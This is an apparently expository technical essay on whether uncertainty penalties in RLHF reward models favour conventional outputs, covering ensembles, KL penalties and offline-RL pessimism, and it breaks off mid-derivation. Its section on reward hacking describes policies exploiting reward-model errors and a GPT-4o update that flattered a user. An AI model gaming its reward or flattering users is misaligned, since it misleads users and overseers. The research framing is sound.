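# Whether uncertainty penalties on reward push language models toward conventional outputs

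## Reward models, uncertainty penalties and what counts as a conventional answer

Developers train large language models partly on human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model is trained to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is unreliable on answers unlike the ones people compared. One remedy is an uncertainty penalty, an amount subtracted from an answer's score when the reward model's prediction is uncertain. Some unfamiliar answers are good, though, and the penalty may discourage those too.

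Suppose a user asks for a toast for a retiring accountant. Most models will write a stock toast that thanks the accountant for years of service and makes a mild joke about spreadsheets. Suppose one sampled answer is instead a spoken balance sheet, with thirty years of favours as liabilities and the friendships as assets, and the guests would love it. If the training comparisons contained nothing similar, the reward model's score for this toast is close to a guess. An uncertainty penalty lowers that score, and training then makes such toasts rarer. The same penalty would also lower the score of gibberish that the reward model happened to overrate, which is what its designers want. How much the penalty should worry us as a cause of conventional output therefore depends on how often it lowers the scores of good toasts, how often it lowers those of gibberish, and what else in training favours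 familiar answers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers so that it follows instructions. They then collect preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt with the better one labeled, and fit a reward model to the labels. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

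The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For each labelled pair the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen response leads by two points, the model predicts an 88% chance that a rater prefers it, and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected response leads by two points, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the scores toward the other order.

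The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. Anyone who compares scores across several reward models must therefore put them on a common scale first. More important for the toast example, the loss covers only the responses in the data. It constrains the score of a balance-sheet toast indirectly, through what the network generalizes from other toasts.

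What a reward model learns also depends on where its training pairs come from. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the fine-tuned language model wrote both responses to each of 46,000 prompts, so the reward model's training covered roughly what the language model already tended to write.

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, since for each prompt it amounts to a probability distribution over responses. They write it $\pi$, and they keep a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual objective is to maximize

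$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, the trainer subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each sampled response, so a response that has become ten times more likely than it was under the reference policy loses $2.3\beta$ of reward. Lambert notes that the penalty is largest where the policy puts substantial probability on text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

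A KL penalty compares the probabilities that two language models assign to a response, regardless of how well the preference data covers that response. An uncertainty penalty depends only on the reward model, so it is unaffected by how likely the reference policy is to produce the response.

### Reward hacking

If a policy trains for long enough against a fixed reward model, its score keeps rising, but its answers often get worse after an initial improvement. This is called reward hacking, or overoptimization, and it happens because the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. Its scores also rise on new prompts, but they no longer track what people want. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

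Measuring this with human raters at every step would be expensive, so researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in their place. The gold model labels the pairs, a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The gap between the two models' scores shows the hacking. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes a real case in which the prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. After heavy optimization, the policy answered with repetitive text about ensuring integrity, compliance and quality, which the proxy scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

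Milder cases reach the public. Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!", hedging, and flattery among the common signs. He also describes the April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model validated a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.

Few comparisons in the data resemble either the looping answer or the balance-sheet toast. Uncertainty penalties assume that the size of the reward's error is bounded by some function of the uncertainty, an assumption that *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes explicit. The bound doesn't give the direction of the error, so a highly uncertain score may be far too high or far too low. Penalties subtract from uncertain scores because a policy that searches for high scores will find overestimates more often than underestimates. This reasoning is sound on average, but subtracting makes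 the error larger for a toast whose score was already too low.

### Cautious scores

Pessimism means choosing by a cautious lower estimate of reward instead of the average estimate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general form as $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, $\alpha$ is an estimate of its uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Methods differ mainly in how they obtain $\alpha$.

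The uncertainty estimate most often comes from a reward ensemble, which is several reward models trained separately. Coste and colleagues train five on identical data with different random seeds, which change the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The five models should give similar scores where the data clearly determines the score, but their scores can differ more where it doesn't. The paper compares three ways of combining the five scores. Mean optimization averages them, and worst-case optimization takes the minimum. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean and subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance across the models.

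Here are invented scores for the two toasts, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock toast | 2.4, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Balance-sheet toast | 4, 4, 3, 3, 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The balance-sheet toast has a variance of 1.2, so its penalty is 0.6. It wins on the mean, loses badly on the minimum because one model in five gives it a low score, and loses narrowly under the variance penalty. It would win under that penalty if $\lambda$ were below about 0.42. The value of 0.5 is realistic in that Coste and colleagues found it worked best in their best-of-n tests, where the system samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score. However, the effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards.

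Averaging the five models' scores is not cautious, because one model that wildly overrates a response raises the mean, and the policy can exploit that model. If the reward is the minimum score instead, one low score is enough to give a response a low reward, however high the other four are. Taking the minimum is also attractive because it has no parameters to tune.

These rules turn out to be close relatives. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward of a response as a random variable and let an imaginary adversary tilt its distribution toward low values, at a cost. The resulting cautious score is

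$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The formula approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because a large $\beta$ penalizes tilting heavily, and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. If the reward has a Gaussian distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance times $1/(2\beta)$, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda$ fixed. For simplicity, the derivation sets this $\beta$ equal to the KL coefficient, although the two have different functions and need not be equal.

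For the balance-sheet toast with $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives 2.29 and the variance rule gives a similar 2.40. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exact formula gives 1.40, but the variance rule uses $\lambda = 2$ and gives 0.6, which is below the lowest of the five models' scores. A strong variance penalty can therefore be more pessimistic than the worst case, as Hahami and colleagues point out. This flaw specifically affects responses with widely scattered scores.

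A variance estimated from five numbers is also imprecise, with a relative error of about 71% by the same paper's calculation. If the true variance for the toast were 1.2, another ensemble of five could easily produce a penalty of 0.2 or 1.0 instead of the 0.6 produced here, and whether the toast won would depend on which penalty it received.

Some methods subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, which penalizes large disagreements less and small ones more. A quantile version, which Hahami and colleagues credit to Dorka (2024), trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores and optimizes one of its lower quantiles. A Bayesian version, such as that of Yang and colleagues, computes a spread of plausible weights for a single reward model and uses it to calculate a spread of scores, which should widen as responses move away from the training data.

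### Missing data and divided raters

Uncertainty about a score can be epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more labels would reduce it, or aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the data that more labels can't remove. The uncertainty about the balance-sheet toast is epistemic, because the scores would settle if raters saw a few hundred such toasts. A toast that roasts the accountant mercilessly would be an aleatoric case if half the raters found it hilarious and half found it cruel, since more labels would only measure that split more precisely.

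Splits like this are common. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent such splits only by shrinking the difference in scores. A 75–25 split corresponds to a lead of 1.1 points, and an even split to no lead. The merciless roast gets the same score as its rival, and so would a bland toast that raters could not tell from the rival.

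Under the standard assumptions, the spread of an ensemble mostly measures epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ*, a 2026 comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, assumes a fixed underlying reward function and puts all the randomness in the rater's choice, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward must be epistemic. Given plenty of data on roasts, five reward models would all learn the same small margin and their variance would be low. In practice the separation is less clean, because noisy labels also slow down learning and so widen the spread when data is short.

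Other reward models predict a mean and a variance for each response, with the variance intended to capture disagreement among raters. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine these values, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. They fix this by adding coarse labels that indicate whether a response clears each of two quality thresholds.

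A penalty on disagreement among annotators would favour answers that nobody minds over answers that some people love, even with unlimited data. This would push outputs toward blandness for reasons that have little to do with unfamiliarity. Some systems also penalise disagreement within an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* combines both kinds of disagreement in one filter. An experiment on such a system cannot by itself show which of the two changed the outputs.

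### Less diverse, less novel, or missing the good rare answer

A conventional output is one typical of the reference policy or of the preference data. These definitions agree when the reference policy generated the responses in the data, as in the experiments above. They can differ when a developer buys or borrows comparisons of other models' answers, because a response that is common in the data may then be rare for the policy.

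The claim that a penalty makes a model conventional can mean that the model's answers to a given prompt have become more alike, that they have moved closer to the usual answers, or that good but improbable answers have disappeared. *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that distinguish such claims. Let $d(y, y')$ be a measure of how different two responses are. Diversity is the expected $d$ between two responses sampled independently for the same prompt. Novelty is the expected distance from a sampled response to the nearest member of a reference set supplied by a base model. Quality is the average usefulness of the responses.

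To see how far these can diverge, suppose the reference set is four stock toasts, each at a distance of 0.6 from the others, and the balance-sheet toast is 0.9 from all of them.

| What the policy writes | Diversity | Novelty | Chance of a balance-sheet toast in 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four stock toasts, equally often | 0.45 | 0 | 0% |
| The same balance-sheet toast every time | 0 | 0.9 | 100% |
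| Stock toasts, with a balance sheet once in 100 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 87% |

The policy that rotates among stock toasts is diverse but entirely conventional, while the policy with one brilliant trick is maximally novel but repeats itself. The last column matters if a penalty removes the rare balance sheet from the policy that occasionally writes one. Diversity then falls from 0.46 to 0.45 and novelty from 0.01 to zero, changes too small for any real experiment to detect. Yet a user who samples 200 toasts to find the best goes from very likely getting the great one to never getting it.

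The gap between diversity and novelty also appears in real models. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate outputs from three open-weight models on four creative tasks, using a scale of 1 to 5. Plain sampling averaged 1.92 for diversity and 1.00, the lowest possible score, for novelty. That novelty score is roughly what one should expect when the reference responses come from a base model. Varying the system prompt raised diversity to 3.43 and novelty to 3.34, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30.

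### What the usual measures test

Most published measures assess only diversity. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the next token, averaged over the text, and low entropy means that the model concentrates on few continuations. The distinct n-gram score divides the number of different word sequences of length n by the total number. Self-BLEU applies BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation, between each response and the others, so a high value means repetition. Embedding distance converts each response to a vector with a network such as Sentence-BERT and averages the distances between vectors, which is meant to capture meaning more than wording. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) computes several of these measures within ten completions of each instruction and averages the results over instructions. Measuring within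 each instruction matters because a model could vary its answers across instructions while giving the same answer every time to each one.

These measures often move together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and n-gram diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In a case study of OLMo-2-7B, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that word-based and embedding-based measures showed the same loss of diversity across training stages.

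*A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that distinct n-gram scores are sensitive to length, which a corrected version called EAD tries to fix, and that the score does not reliably rise with the number of different sequences. The survey also found papers using the same name for different formulas. *NoveltyBench* (2025) makes a more basic criticism, that word overlap and embedding distance do not reliably separate answers that differ in substance from answers that differ in tone or length. That benchmark trains a classifier to judge whether two answers are functionally equivalent and counts the distinct groups. Despite the benchmark's name, this count measures diversity rather than novelty, since it compares a model's answers with each other.

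Measuring novelty requires comparing outputs with something outside the sample. The same tools often work, such as embedding distance to the nearest reference response, but few researchers use them this way. Estève and colleagues examined 188 papers that quantify diversity and found comparisons against a reference set in just over 20 cases. Definitions of novelty also vary. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) scores novelty by how much the spread of word meanings within a text differs from that of a reference corpus, in either direction, so a text whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel.

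None of these measures tests whether a model still produces good rare answers. Testing that requires drawing many samples per prompt and judging the quality of each, as in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Judging quality is straightforward for mathematics and code but much harder for toasts.

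## The argument from offline reinforcement learning that penalties favour familiar answers

The claim that uncertainty penalties favour familiar answers comes from offline reinforcement learning. In this setting, a system learns how to act from a fixed set of records, such as hospital files or logs of human driving, and can't try anything new. If no patient in the files received a certain treatment, the system can't find out how well that treatment works.

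Training against a frozen reward model is similar. The policy can write any number of new toasts, but no person rates them, and the reward model's scores for them are based on the old comparisons. In the theory, the preference data therefore correspond to the hospital files, a prompt to a patient, and a response to a treatment.

### Why offline learners subtract uncertainty

Suppose there are 102 possible toasts, and people rate them one at a time instead of comparing them. The stock toast has a true value of 1 and has 100 ratings. The balance-sheet toast has a true value of 2 but only one rating. The other 100 toasts each have a true value of 0 and one rating. Individual ratings vary around a toast's true value with a standard deviation of 1.

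A system that picks the highest average rating will almost always pick a toast with a single rating, because the luckiest of the 100 worthless toasts typically scores about 2.5. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem spurious correlation, because the errors that inflate an option's estimate also make the system choose it. To correct for it, they subtract a margin for error that shrinks as data accumulates. If the margin is $3/\sqrt{n}$ for a toast with $n$ ratings, the stock toast loses 0.3 points and every other toast loses 3.

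| Rule | Picks the balance-sheet toast | Picks the stock toast | Picks a worthless toast | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 32% | under 1% | 68% | 0.64 |
| Highest average minus margin | 5% | 94% | 1% | 1.03 |

The cautious rule does much better on average, because it avoids the worthless toasts. It also almost never picks the best one.

This is the lower-confidence-bound rule. It requires margins wide enough that, with high probability, every true value lies within its margin of the estimate. Given that, a guarantee follows in one line, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe as folklore. Let $a$ be the option the rule picks and $c$ any other option, with true values $\mu$, estimates $\hat\mu$ and margins $b$. Then

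$$\mu_a \;\ge\; \hat\mu_a - b_a \;\ge\; \hat\mu_c - b_c \;\ge\; \mu_c - 2b_c$$

The first and last steps hold because the margins are wide enough, and the middle step holds because the rule selected $a$. The chosen option can therefore be worse than any rival by at most twice that rival's margin. This bound doesn't depend on any other option's margin, so the number of badly measured, worthless toasts doesn't matter.

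Jin and colleagues prove the equivalent result for decisions made over many steps. The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also show that no method can do much better in the worst case.

A policy is well covered if the data determines its value precisely. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure this with a coefficient that is lower when coverage is better:

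$$C^\star = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the policy that the learner hopes to match and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the data. If $\pi^\star$ always gives a toast that makes up a quarter of the data, the coefficient $C^\star$ is 4. For a toast that makes up one in 10,000 responses, it is 10,000. The guarantee requires an amount of data proportional to $C^\star$, so it requires 2,500 times as much for the second policy. If the data never contains the toast, the coefficient is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply.

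Methods without pessimism have weaker guarantees, which depend on the worst coefficient across all policies. The data would then have to cover every possible response, including those that no sensible policy would give, whereas with pessimism the data only need to cover the good ones.

### From the guarantee to the toast

Applied to language models, the argument is that a reward model is less certain about responses unlike those in its training pairs, so the penalty ranks an excellent unfamiliar response below a familiar one with the same estimated reward.

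The penalty can make an unfamiliar response such as the balance-sheet toast lose even if the reward model's average score for it is exactly right. The argument is stronger when the reference policy wrote the training pairs, because the familiar responses are then the ones that policy usually gives. If developers later collect more comparisons from the trained policy, balance-sheet toasts will be rarer in the new data too, so the uncertainty about them will persist.

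How large an advantage does a novel response need? Let the novel response have mean reward $\hat r_n$ and variance $v_n$, and the conventional one $\hat r_c$ and $v_c$. The novel response loses when $\hat r_n - \lambda v_n < \hat r_c - \lambda v_c$, which rearranges to

$$\hat r_n - \hat r_c < \lambda\,(v_n - v_c)$$

The higher-variance answer loses if its lead in mean reward is smaller than $\lambda$ times its extra variance. In the earlier ensemble example, the balance-sheet toast led by 0.5 but needed a lead of 0.6, so it lost.

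The penalty changes the outcome only when the novel response has the higher mean reward and its lead is below this threshold. If the reward model gives the balance-sheet toast a lower mean than the stock toast, the balance-sheet toast would lose even without the penalty, and the cause is the reward model or the data. Counting the good novel responses that a penalized model fails to produce would therefore overstate the penalty's effect.

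Barla and colleagues motivate pessimism with an example of two answers. The first has an estimated reward that is higher by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ but much less certain. They consider it more reasonable to choose the second, whereas standard training would choose the first. The example is persuasive because, even if the estimates are right, choosing the second answer loses only $\epsilon$ in reward.

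The penalty, however, has no such limit. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it rejects a novel answer whose variance is 4 higher than the familiar answer's, even if the novel answer's mean score is up to 2 points higher. If the mean scores are right, a rater would prefer a novel answer with a 2-point lead about 88% of the time. Rejecting it makes sense only if high scores for uncertain answers tend to be overestimates, as they are when a policy has searched widely for high scores. If the mean scores had already been corrected for that bias, choosing the higher mean would be best on average, and any further penalty would reduce reward.

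Best-of-n sampling applies the threshold strictly because it selects only the highest-scoring response, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is more gradual. Its optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. An uncertainty penalty therefore multiplies the odds of the novel response against the conventional one by $e^{-\lambda(v_n - v_c)/\beta}$. For the two toasts, the odds fall by a little under half if $\beta = 1$, but by a factor of about 400, which is close to a ban, if $\beta = 0.1$.

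### An ensemble that needs agreement

Barla and colleagues apply pessimism to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Their version, PEPO, splits the preference data into several parts and trains a policy on each. It then rescales each policy and gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns it. A single policy can therefore make a response rare by giving it a low probability, much as a single low score does when an ensemble takes the minimum.

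The system samples a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that falls as the other policies disagree. This takes longer when the policies share few likely answers. Barla and colleagues suggest that the system could answer that it doesn't know if it runs out of attempts. That makes sense for a factual question, where disagreement suggests that none of the policies has the answer, but less sense for a toast, where three policies could each give high probability to a different good one and share little except stock phrases.

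In the paper's tests, PEPO avoided the decline that ordinary DPO showed after the first few passes through the data. At its best point, it beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons with a Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral-7B. The better of two rival pessimistic methods scored 70.7% and 82.8%. Requiring agreement therefore improved typical answers, but win rates don't measure whether it also removed unusual good ones, because a model that gives the same good answer every time can still win most comparisons.

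### Staying inside the data by design

Some methods explicitly distinguish the states and actions that the data covers from those it does not. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, prove that a more conservative update can, in certain settings, find approximately the best policy within the covered states and actions. The guarantee does not extend to better policies outside them.

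*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), the most literal version of this approach for language models. The reward model keeps the part of the network that predicts the next token, and developers train it both to score responses and to predict the text in the preference data. Its predictions show which tokens the data supports at each point in a response. During reinforcement learning, BSPO gives unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. Dai and colleagues prove that BSPO converges to the best policy among those that use only supported tokens.

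Excluding choices the data doesn't support can be both harsher and more lenient on unusual responses than an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the balance-sheet toast opens with the word "Liabilities". If the data doesn't support that opening, the toast is excluded however high its reward, whereas a large enough lead in reward would outweigh an uncertainty penalty. If the opening is rare but supported, the toast keeps its full score. Much depends on the cutoff, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, and any implementation has to set which probabilities count as zero.

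Dai and colleagues tested whether support predicts how reliable the reward model is. They paired responses collected throughout reinforcement learning with responses from the starting model, and used a gold model to judge which was better. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.10% when they didn't. Since guessing would give 50%, banning unsupported tokens discards mostly noise, along with a little information about which unfamiliar responses are good.

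The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of three sizes. Gold reward rose throughout training with BSPO and ended higher than with any of the five alternatives. These included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models that used either the variance rule or the minimum. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply under the traditional methods as reward hacking set in.

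BSPO also reached a larger KL divergence from the starting model than runs with a KL penalty could reach without reward hacking. So a policy can stay within the data and still move far from the starting model. But a large KL divergence doesn't imply variety or novelty. If a policy always gives the same response, and the starting model gave that response a probability of 1%, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats even though the outputs have no diversity.

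### Researchers who call the constraints too conservative

Several groups that build such methods complain that the usual constraints are too tight. Dai and colleagues object that KL penalties, uncertainty penalties and ensembles change the scores of responses both inside and outside the data, which may steer the policy away from the best response that the data supports. The members of an ensemble can disagree about a familiar response too, and the penalty then lowers its score even though the data supports it. BSPO's higher gold reward fits this complaint, but it could also come from better control of reward hacking, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

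Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that KL penalties restrict the policy too much because they constrain the probability of every token. Their reward model compresses each response into a vector that keeps what predicts human preference and drops other details. They penalize a response by its vector's Mahalanobis distance from the vectors of the fine-tuned model's answers, which gives more weight to directions where those answers vary little. They prove that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

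This penalty appears to discourage responses unlike the model's old answers, but Miao and colleagues found that ordinary responses after reinforcement learning stayed close to the old ones in this space, while responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking were clear outliers. The pattern held for four language models, although it did not appear in the internal representations of a standard reward model. A response can therefore have new wording and still receive a small penalty if it resembles the old answers in the qualities that predict preference. The finding doesn't establish how large the penalty would be for a response that is good in a new way, since the ordinary responses in the study may not have included any.

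With Llama2-7B, the distance penalty beat a KL penalty on the same reward model in 57.0% of GPT-4's comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost in 13.0%, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts, it won 30.0% and lost 24.2%. These results support the view that the KL penalty lowered quality, at least on helpfulness.

A third complaint comes from work on automatic replies to hotel reviews. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, argue that DPO's implicit KL constraint is overly conservative because it ties the policy to the data's distribution, including its mediocre parts. A support constraint would be looser because it only requires the policy to avoid responses that are very unlikely under the data. They approximate one by training a second network to estimate a reply's probability given the human replies in the data, and adding the logarithm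 of that probability to the training objective.

However, this term increases with a reply's probability, so among supported replies it rewards the most typical human ones over rarer ones. Removing it lowered the BERTScore F1 on negative reviews from 0.2087 to 0.1773. That score measures how similar in meaning a reply is to the one a hotel manager actually wrote, so the looser constraint made replies more like the human ones. This may well be an improvement for hotels, but it isn't evidence that relaxing conservatism produces less conventional text.

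All three groups use "conservative" to mean that a constraint stops the policy from reaching higher quality. Their results make it plausible that common constraints block some good responses, but none of these comparisons tests whether the blocked responses were unusual.

### Coverage is not the same as familiarity

The guarantee limits regret, which is how far the chosen policy falls short of a rival policy. The lower-confidence-bound rule will still choose a response that the data doesn't cover if its estimate is high enough. Jin and colleagues point out that their method, unlike many others, doesn't require the learned policy to stay close to the one that generated the data. They add that the learned policy can outperform the old one when the data contains good actions that the old policy seldom took.

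In the simplest case, where each response stands alone, the margin depends on the number of times a response appears, not its share of the data. Suppose one kind of toast appears 460 times in 46,000 examples and another appears 20,000 times. Before scaling, their margins are about 0.05 and 0.01. The rarer toast makes up only 1% of the data, but its extra penalty is small, and a modest advantage in quality would overcome it. The penalty therefore does fairly little to discourage unusual toasts that appear a reasonable number of times, and the argument applies mainly to toasts that hardly appear at all.

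Even those may escape, because reward models generalize. In the linear case that Jin and colleagues analyse, the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features $\phi$, and the margin is

$$b(\phi) = \kappa\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1} \phi}, \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the examples in the data and $\kappa$ sets the overall size. The matrix $\Lambda$ records how much data there is in each direction of feature space, and the margin is large only for responses that point in directions with little data.

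Suppose each toast has three features: warmth, wit and accounting format. The data consists of 100 purely warm toasts, with features (1, 0, 0), and 100 purely witty ones, with features (0, 1, 0). A new toast that combines warmth and wit, with features (0.7, 0.7, 0), is unlike any in the data, but its margin is only $0.10\kappa$, the same as for a purely warm toast, because the data already determines the value of warmth and of wit. A balance-sheet toast with features (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) has a margin of $0.51\kappa$, almost all of it from the accounting format.

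In this setting, the penalty therefore applies to new qualities but not to new combinations of familiar ones. If the reward model has no feature for accounting format and represents the balance-sheet toast only as warm and witty, the toast is not penalised either. The linear assumption makes this result too easy to reach, because it rules out warmth and wit spoiling each other when combined. Barla and colleagues also note that margins of this kind offer little practical guidance for modern language models. It is an empirical question whether the uncertainty estimates developers use in practice rise on good novel answers.

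Broader data weakens the argument further. Jin and colleagues show that if the data varies enough in every feature direction, the learned policy's shortfall from the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ recorded examples. Real preference datasets differ greatly in how varied they are. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of language models that includes GPT-4. Many of those responses would be unusual for a 7-billion-parameter policy, but a reward model trained on them would have low uncertainty about them, so a penalty could even help the policy move away from its usual outputs.

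### When pessimism is no better than the alternatives

Xiao and colleagues ask whether caution is the right response to uncertainty. They study the simplest offline problem, in which a learner picks one of $k$ options using a fixed number of past observations of each. Their rules add a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each option's average, where $n$ is the number of observations of that option. A rule is pessimistic if the multiple is negative, neutral if it is zero, and optimistic if it is positive. Optimistic rules favour uncertain options.

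Within a suitable range of multiples, all of these rules have the same worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. The option with the fewest observations determines the worst case, and no adjustment can make up for the missing data. Xiao and colleagues conclude that worst-case regret is too weak a criterion to justify pessimism. They also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem, since any rule that does well on one problem does far worse than a suitable alternative on some other problem.

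Whether the pessimistic or the optimistic rule does better depends on which options the data covers. If the data covers only bad options, the pessimistic rule picks one of them, while the optimistic rule picks a good option that nobody has tried. If it covers some good options and no bad ones, the pessimistic rule picks a good one, while the optimistic rule can pick an untested bad one. To choose a good option, the pessimistic rule needs data that covers at least one good option well, whereas the optimistic rule needs data that covers all the worse ones.

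The second requirement is usually much harder to meet. Xiao and colleagues compare regret bounds when a random subset of options has plentiful data and the rest have one observation each. With ten options, five of them well observed, pessimism has the better bound at least 99.6% of the time. In their simulations, pessimism also tended to come out ahead in actual performance as the number of options grew. No dataset can meet the requirement for language models, because none can cover all the gibberish that a policy might write.

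But preference data consists largely of fluent, typical responses, not a random subset of possible ones. It therefore usually includes a decent response, which favours pessimism, but is also more likely to lack the best one. Whether pessimism does better then depends on how many bad responses look as promising as the good novel one. In the example with 102 toasts, 100 of them worthless, the cautious rule averaged 1.03 and the neutral rule 0.64. With only 20 worthless toasts, the cautious rule averaged 1.04 and the neutral rule 1.10. A better reward model, or a policy that rarely writes nonsense, would have a similar effect, so the case for a strong penalty would weaken as models improve.

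Xiao and colleagues do find one criterion that favours pessimism. When they measure regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value, pessimism is nearly optimal and the other two rules are not. This criterion allows more regret when the best option has little data, so it gives little weight to the failure that the balance-sheet toast illustrates. A developer who cares about rare excellent responses has reason to reject it.

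Optimism is useful when a system can try an uncertain option and see the result, a case this offline comparison leaves out. A bad choice then uses up one trial and yields information. Jin and colleagues observe that their penalty is the exploration bonus of ordinary reinforcement learning with its sign reversed. If a person could rate the balance-sheet toast before the next round of training, its high uncertainty would be a reason to sample it.

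## The view that the KL penalty is the stronger anchor

Training runs that use an uncertainty penalty usually keep the KL penalty as well. The KL penalty directly discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, while the uncertainty penalty discourages them only if the reward model's uncertainty about them is also high. So when a trained model gives conventional answers, the KL penalty seems the more likely cause. Some researchers argue that an uncertainty penalty makes the KL penalty unnecessary, in which case using one could let a model move further from the reference policy's answers.

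Which penalty restrains a model more depends on the two coefficients. The comparison can be calculated exactly for a policy trained to its optimum.

### The best policy under both penalties

Take a single prompt, and let $\mu(y)$ and $\sigma^2(y)$ be the mean and variance of the reward model's estimate for response $y$. With both penalties, the trainer maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big[\mu(y) - \lambda\sigma^2(y)\big] \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

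Now define a candidate policy, where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \lambda\sigma^2(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

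The exponential splits into two factors, and the uncertainty factor can be grouped with the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{-\lambda\sigma^2(y)/\beta}$$

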